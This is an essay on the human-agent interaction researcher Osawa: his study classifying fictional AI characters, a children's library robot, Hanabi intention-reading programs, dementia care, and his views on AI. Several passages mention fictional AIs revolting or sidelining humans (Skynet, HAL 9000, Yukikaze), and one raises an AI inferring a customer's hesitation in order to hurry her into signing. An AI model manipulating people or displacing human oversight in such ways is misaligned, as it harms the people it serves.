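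Two experts then rated the characters on a five-step scale from 0 to 1. The main analysis used nine traits: friendliness, range of abilities, consciousness, language, learning, physical presence, human shape, connection to networks, and how far the AI acted as a crowd. An animal-shaped robot, for instance, got 0.25 for human shape. The raters agreed closely. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement.

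Each character was now a row of numbers. To group them, the team started with every character in its own group and repeatedly merged the two groups whose union added least to the variation within groups. They settled on four groups. They also ran a principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of traits along which the characters differ most. They named the first combination "intelligence" and the second "humanity", and used them as the axes of the map. The two axes capture only 43.3% of the variation, so characters close together on the map may still differ a good deal.

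| Type | Characters | Typical traits | Examples | Typical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 46 | Conscious, fluent, human-shaped | Astro Boy; the robots of *I, Robot* | Housework |
| Buddy | 26 | Conscious, rarely human-shaped, works with people | HAL 9000; the combat aircraft Yukikaze | Military tasks |
| Infrastructure | 25 | Networked and versatile, often less physical | Skynet; Wintermute in *Neuromancer* | Managing facilities |
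| Mechanical | 18 | Little consciousness, language or learning | Robot Mother in "The Mechanical Mice" | Anything from babysitting to weapons |

When Keio University reprinted the map in the 2025 bulletin, the caption described two of the types as underrepresented without naming them. Osawa's comments suggest these are the buddy and infrastructure types, where he sees potential for new agents. The counts don't support this, since the mechanical type is the smallest. But the counts can't show how common any type is in science fiction, because the experts chose for variety and tried to leave out near-copies.

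Osawa's claim that the human and mechanical types have been around for a long time is better supported. The earliest infrastructure AI in the sample, which is built from telephone networks, appears in Shinichi Hoshi's *Voice Net* (1970). His preference for the two other types makes more sense as a judgement about which stories are useful. In the 2022 paper, he and his colleagues argue that buddy stories can help people think about how to divide decisions between a driver or pilot and a machine.

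### Revolt in the stories and in the data

The bulletin lists "Rebellion" under the human type, alongside household chores and encounters with other cultures. The connection goes back to Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot" and in which artificial workers rise against their makers. Osawa and colleagues see such characters as reflecting racial discrimination and slave labour. If so, part of what the audience fears is the anger of people society has mistreated.

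This link does not come from the statistics, because the experts did not rate rebellion as a trait. The closest trait they rated was friendliness. The human type had the highest average, 0.84, and the infrastructure type, which includes Skynet, the system that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films, had 0.82. None of the differences between the types was statistically significant.

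Fiction's best-known killer AIs also fall into different types. Skynet belongs to the infrastructure type, its T-800 robot to the human type and HAL 9000 to the buddy type. Osawa and colleagues describe several ways fictional AI can go wrong besides revolt. Mechanical characters do damage because they cannot adapt, and some buddy characters go out of control when human orders put them in a dilemma.

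They suggest calming public worries about AI by separating fears that come from literary images of humans and tools from concerns based on real technology. For instance, they say researchers should not use a human-like character to explain a system that runs part of society's infrastructure. This is a good reply to someone who imagines the software behind a power grid resenting its owners, but it doesn't address the worry that a capable system will carry out a badly framed order with disastrous results, which would require no resentment. A map of stories also cannot show how likely any of this is. Osawa is not known to have replied to warnings of human extinction or to calls for a pause in AI development, although his 2026 interview with Keio University touches on the prospect of AI ruling over people.

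Osawa and his colleagues most strongly recommend *Beatless*, Satoshi Hase's novel about androids in a world run by highly advanced AI. Lacia, who looks human, is the interface to an infrastructure AI. Agents like her influence people through social cues, including gender, very much like the machine "trying to attract us" in the Huawei interview. Hase also asks who is responsible for such an AI's decisions, and he presses the question much harder than Osawa does in the interview. Hase is one of the paper's authors, so the recommendation is not disinterested, though the book suits the purpose.

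### Japanese and Western images of AI

Osawa provides material for the common generalisation that Westerners fear robots and the Japanese befriend them, but he does not test it. He and his colleagues trace the fear of uncontrollable creations from the golem of Jewish folklore through *Frankenstein* to *R.U.R.* They present Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics as a response to that fear, but note that the laws are a narrative device. In the project's final report, Osawa says that Astro Boy and other AI characters in post-war fiction worked much as aliens do in other stories, by bringing different values into human society. He also says Japan's fiction helped its robotics and AI develop in their own way instead of simply following America.

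However, he thinks engineers can misuse Japanese stories as easily as Western ones. He cites the anthropologist Jennifer Robertson, who argues that Japanese visions of a robotic future uncritically borrowed ideals of masculinity from older science fiction and so repeated its assumptions about men and women.

The map does not support the generalisation, since it puts Astro Boy and Asimov's robots in the same group. With 55 Japanese works and 52 American ones, the team could have compared the two countries, but did not do so in the paper. They caution that their results may reflect a Japanese background, because all the experts lived in Japan. Osawa did plan a cultural comparison with two researchers abroad, Omar Mubin and Mohammad Obaid. The team built an English survey site for it, but the pandemic and the slow acceptance of the paper delayed the full survey beyond the end of the project.

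## The 2025 and 2026 interviews on living with AI

Osawa's two most recent interviews, both for Keio University, are mainly about how people might live alongside AI. In both, he uses the example of a robot in a primary school library in Tsukuba.

### Catalytic agents and the library robot

A pupil types in a book's title and a few lines about it. When another child clicks on the title, the robot introduces the book aloud, with gestures and facial expressions. According to Keio University's 2025 bulletin, the children loved choosing the robot's expressions and colours, and older pupils began teaching younger ones how to use it. Osawa calls the robot a catalytic agent because its presence got the children to help one another.

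Kudo, Sato and colleagues (2017) had already proposed a book-introducing agent that primary-school children could program themselves, in *Motivating Reading by Book Recommendation Robot Programmed by Children*. Osawa, Horino and Sato (2022), in *Social agents as catalysts*, then tried an improved version in a school for more than a year, while COVID-19 was limiting contact between children. They report confirming that the children could keep using the robot for a long time without getting bored. They also analysed how pupils had made the most-viewed introductions. They report as observations, rather than confirmed results, that children taught younger pupils, tried to advertise, worked in groups and became more interested in technology.

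Observations at one school cannot rule out that older pupils would have taught younger ones just as eagerly if the school had bought a 3D printer. In the 2026 interview, Keio University reports as confirmed that even children who weren't fond of books became interested, but Osawa and colleagues do not claim this in their summary of the experiment.

In 2025 Osawa's laboratory was also developing a system in which children learn by teaching the agent. In *The Imagination of Keio Science and Technology*, a longer web version of the bulletin, Osawa (2025) says such an agent need not be smarter than people and that "a bit more clumsy than a human is just right". The word in the Japanese text, *manuke*, is closer to "dim" or "goofy".

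The reasoning is sensible. A girl who explains fractions to an agent that learns slowly has to put the steps in order, and may discover one she never understood. But the agent has to make useful mistakes, because if it understands nothing, she has nothing to correct. The library robot is not a test of this idea, since the older pupils there were teaching other children. A proper test would give similar classes the same agent at different levels of ability and compare what the children learned.

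Generative AI complicates the design because current language models can answer far more questions than any ten-year-old. A designer who wants a slow pupil has to make the model simulate ignorance. This pretense is another of the fictions that HAI researchers create for users. It may be harmless, since human teachers also pretend not to know things, but a child who found out could reasonably feel that the agent had never needed her help.

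### Reading a partner's intentions in Hanabi

Even an unintelligent agent has to work out what a person is trying to do. Osawa has studied that ability for over a decade through Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The players build five fireworks, one in each colour, by playing cards in order from 1 to 5. Each card added scores a point, up to 25. On each turn a player can play a card, discard one, or use one of eight shared tokens to tell a partner which of their cards have a certain colour or number. The game ends after three wrong plays.

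In 2015 Osawa, in *協力ゲーム Hanabiにおけるエージェント間の協調行動の分析*, a conference paper on cooperation in the game, described a program that guesses its own cards from its partner's last move. It does this when it has no certain move of its own and its partner holds nothing playable to hint at:

1. The program lists every hand it could be holding.
2. For each possible hand, it goes back one move and works out what it would have done in its partner's place.
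3. If the answer differs from what the partner actually did, it removes that hand from the list.
4. It then counts the possibilities for each card in the hands that remain. If the most common one appears more than 2.5 times as often as the next, the program assumes it holds that card.

Suppose nobody has played a card yet and the partner says that the program's rightmost card is green. It could be any green card. But the partner is most likely to mention it if it is a green 1, which the program could play at once, so the program plays it.

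Osawa ran 100 simulated games with each strategy. Players who could see both hands averaged 24.6 points, while random play averaged 2.20. A program that relied only on what it knew for certain averaged 14.53, and guessing from the partner's behaviour raised this to 15.85. The gain was statistically significant but closed only about 13% of the gap to players who could see both hands. Osawa had chosen the figure of 2.5 because it scored best in preliminary simulations.

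The program assumes that its partner chooses moves the same way it does. This was true in the simulations, where both players used the same method, but people vary. A cautious player might point out a green card just to keep the partner from throwing it away. In the 2025 bulletin, Osawa says that AI plays better when it adapts to its partner's personality, and he wants different designs for bold and cautious players and for quick and slow ones.

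Hanabi has since become a common test for AI. Facebook AI (2019) built a bot that combined a strategy worked out in advance with a search during play, and *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) uses the game to examine large language models. A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) cites earlier research that traced people's advantage in the game to handling the physical pieces, negotiating the rules and coordinating socially, none of which Osawa's program had to do.

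In the 2026 interview, Osawa says AI is becoming able to infer intentions from behaviour and show consideration, which could lead to truly kind services. But a program that can infer what someone wants won't necessarily be kind to them. If it can tell from a customer's hesitation that she is short of money, it could offer her a cheaper plan or hurry her into signing. This problem doesn't arise in Hanabi, because both players share a score. In Werewolf, the other game Osawa studies, players use the same ability to mislead one another.

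### Dignity and dementia care

The 2026 interview also touches on the fear that AI will rule over people. Osawa instead hopes for a world in which, in the interviewer's wording, AI helps people to fulfil their individuality, or dignity. He does not explain why the future people fear could not happen.

AI could also displace people without a revolt. In *Yukikaze*, a series of novels begun in 1979 that Osawa gave as an example of buddy-type AI, a computer concludes that human involvement is inefficient and that the work should be unmanned. After Osawa mentioned the books, an editor of Keio University's bulletin went back to them and wrote that the scene felt different in 2025, now that generative AI was widely known.

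Osawa gives the example of caring for elderly people with dementia. AI could look after them when their behaviour is unsettled, and they could spend their calm hours with family and friends. He then raises the objection that this might conflict with the idea that society should accept people in their weakened states too. He does not settle the matter, and says that technology alone cannot solve such problems.

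A woman with a progressive illness might become frightened most evenings and no longer recognise her husband, who is 78 and has not slept properly for months. If an AI can keep her company until she settles, he may be able to go on caring for her at home, and their mornings together may be happier. She might have wanted this herself. Some people would rather their family did not see them in such a state, and could say so while the illness is still mild.

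But the arrangement could also make life easier for the family while harming her. She may most need a familiar person beside her when she is frightened, and she cannot meaningfully agree to a machine's company if she thinks it is her husband. A care home manager might decide that the AI makes one of the night nurses unnecessary.

The example also fits poorly with Osawa's idea of a catalytic agent. The library robot brought children together, whereas this AI would take over just when a person is hardest to be with. A catalytic AI might stay in the room with the couple and give them something to do together, perhaps by letting her show it how to fold the washing.

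In the 2025 bulletin, Osawa acknowledges that it is hard to set a standard for whether people find an agent acceptable, and that responses vary widely. But he believes the work is worth doing if even one person in ten can be saved. That rule is reasonable for the library robot, because the other nine children can ignore it. It is riskier in dementia care, where the other nine patients might lose their evening visitors.

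### Engineers, politics and the next three months

Osawa concludes that everyone must discuss what kind of future is best, and that engineers "should not avoid points of debate regarding politics and social design". His dementia example shows why, because an engineer can improve the AI that sits with a patient at night, but rules and budgets determine how many nurses are on duty. He doesn't name any policy he would support.

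In a signed column in the 2025 bulletin, he had written that in engineering "you" decide what people cannot yet do and what it would be good for them to be able to do. This fits his later remark if engineers are free to choose what they work on while everyone has a say in how society uses the results. This division is harder to maintain when a company can release a product long before the public has discussed it.

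When the interviewer raises the singularity, Osawa gives no date for it, but says that something extraordinary in human history is happening and that "we don't know what will happen three months from now". He adds that this has been true for a long time. As rich countries and companies race to invest in AI, he is rethinking his own role. In 2025 he said that American and Chinese investment was on a different scale from Japan's, but that Japan had an advantage where AI research meets fields such as materials science, chemistry and biology. He also counted HAI among Japan's strengths.

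If nobody can see three months ahead, Osawa cannot be confident that AI will support people's dignity rather than rule over them. But his uncertainty strengthens the case for starting the political debate early, because such debates usually take much longer than three months.

### "The median of the data"

Two of Osawa's other remarks in the 2026 interview are hard to reconcile. He says that humans used to do the thinking in science while AI helped, but that now "AI itself poses questions, experiments, and derives theories" and might do in a few days what takes a person a year. He also says that the answers of large AI systems are "like the median of the data" and in principle do not make "oneself" happy. A system that could only return the middle of what people had written would not derive many new theories.

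The remark about the median is wrong if taken literally as a claim about ability. A language model calculates how likely each possible next word is, given the conversation so far, rather than picking the middle one of a set of existing answers. Developers also train it further towards answers that people prefer or that pass a check.

Six months after the interview, on 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). He released it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, as they reported in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).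 An average of earlier mathematics would not have contained that proof. But a human had posed the question, so the proof supports Osawa's remark about deriving theories more than his remark about posing questions.

More evidence supports a weaker claim, that models tend to fall back on familiar ideas. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. One possible reason for the contrast is that a computer can check a proof, but there is no comparable check for whether an idea for a study is dull.

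A model can tend towards the familiar and still give personal advice. A widower who asks how to spend his Sundays will probably hear about clubs and volunteering, but if he first describes his marriage, his bad knee and his hatred of clubs, the model can take that into account. Osawa's finding that AI does better at Hanabi when it adapts to the other player also counts against a limit "in principle".

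His remark is more convincing as a claim about values. Suppose an AI has read twenty years of a woman's diaries and correctly predicts that she would be happier in her present job than as a nurse. She can believe the prediction and still train as a nurse, because she cares about more than her own happiness. Osawa is certain that only humans can answer such dilemmas. Better models will not prove him wrong if he means that the decision should belong to the person who has to live with it. But his claim is weaker if he means that people are the best judges of what will make them happy, because they often misjudge this, and a friend or an AI may sometimes recognize it sooner.

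Osawa's account of his childhood suggests that he cares most about who makes the decisions. Rules he could not accept had made him unhappy, and programming gave him a world where he set the rules. In his 2025 column, he recalls accidentally erasing everything on his computer and tearfully spending his pocket money on a new operating system. He still felt some peace, because the responsibility was entirely his.

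One of the books Osawa recommends in the bulletin is a collection by the science-fiction writer Greg Egan. He describes its theme as how people should live if technology could edit feelings such as happiness. This is a harder case because someone who could choose what makes them happy would need a reason other than happiness for choosing it.

### The imagination project

In the 2025 bulletin, Osawa said one challenge was how machines could support or even replace the work of creating visions, as in science-fiction prototyping. This is surprising because he had told Huawei that AI could not replace authors. He might answer that a vision of the future is a practical tool, whereas a novel is one person's communication with another. But he also values prototyping for the discussion it starts, and participants would miss much of that if a machine generated the finished vision.

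Osawa leads a related research project, funded by the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science, that runs from July 2024 to March 2030. Keio University puts its total budget at 88.66 million yen. The main question in Keio's research plan is what human imagination should be like in a society where people live with machines. Experiments can show how AI tools affect imagination, but answering this question also requires judging which effects are good.

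Six groups share the work:

| Group | Main task |
|---|---|
| Literature | Trace how fiction, including film, manga and games, has portrayed post-human societies |
| Educational psychology | Study how children develop imagination and which teaching methods help |
| Informatics, led by Osawa | Analyse how people write with generative AI and develop ways to judge the results |
| Science dialogue | Use stories about possible future science to help people think under uncertainty |
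| Management | Combine companies' long-term planning methods with storytelling |
| Art | Explore what people in a post-human society might find good or beautiful |

The planned experiments on how AI writing tools affect creativity could test some of Osawa's claims most directly. The team also planned a fiction contest with an AI reviewer, with professional critics discussing the results. For 2027, it plans an international symposium of science-fiction writers, with researchers from the United States and China.

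The first year, which ended in March 2025, was mostly preparation. According to Keio University's report to the funder, the Setouchi art festival did not select the team's proposal, but its organising committee in Kagawa agreed to support a workshop the following year. The team postponed analysing the literature. It arranged to pursue the AI-reviewed contest with a committee of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, alongside a competition for scenarios about societies with superintelligence. The cognitive-science conference CogSci accepted a poster on creativity, and team members published a paper on combining science-fiction prototyping with roadmapping, a way of planning how technologies and products will develop.

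In a follow-up review of Keio University's project, the funder observed that the six groups meant very different things by "imagination". It said that turning their results into a rigorous discipline would take considerable effort, and asked Osawa to lead more explicitly. It also could not easily see how the project's events had helped establish the new field or build an international network.
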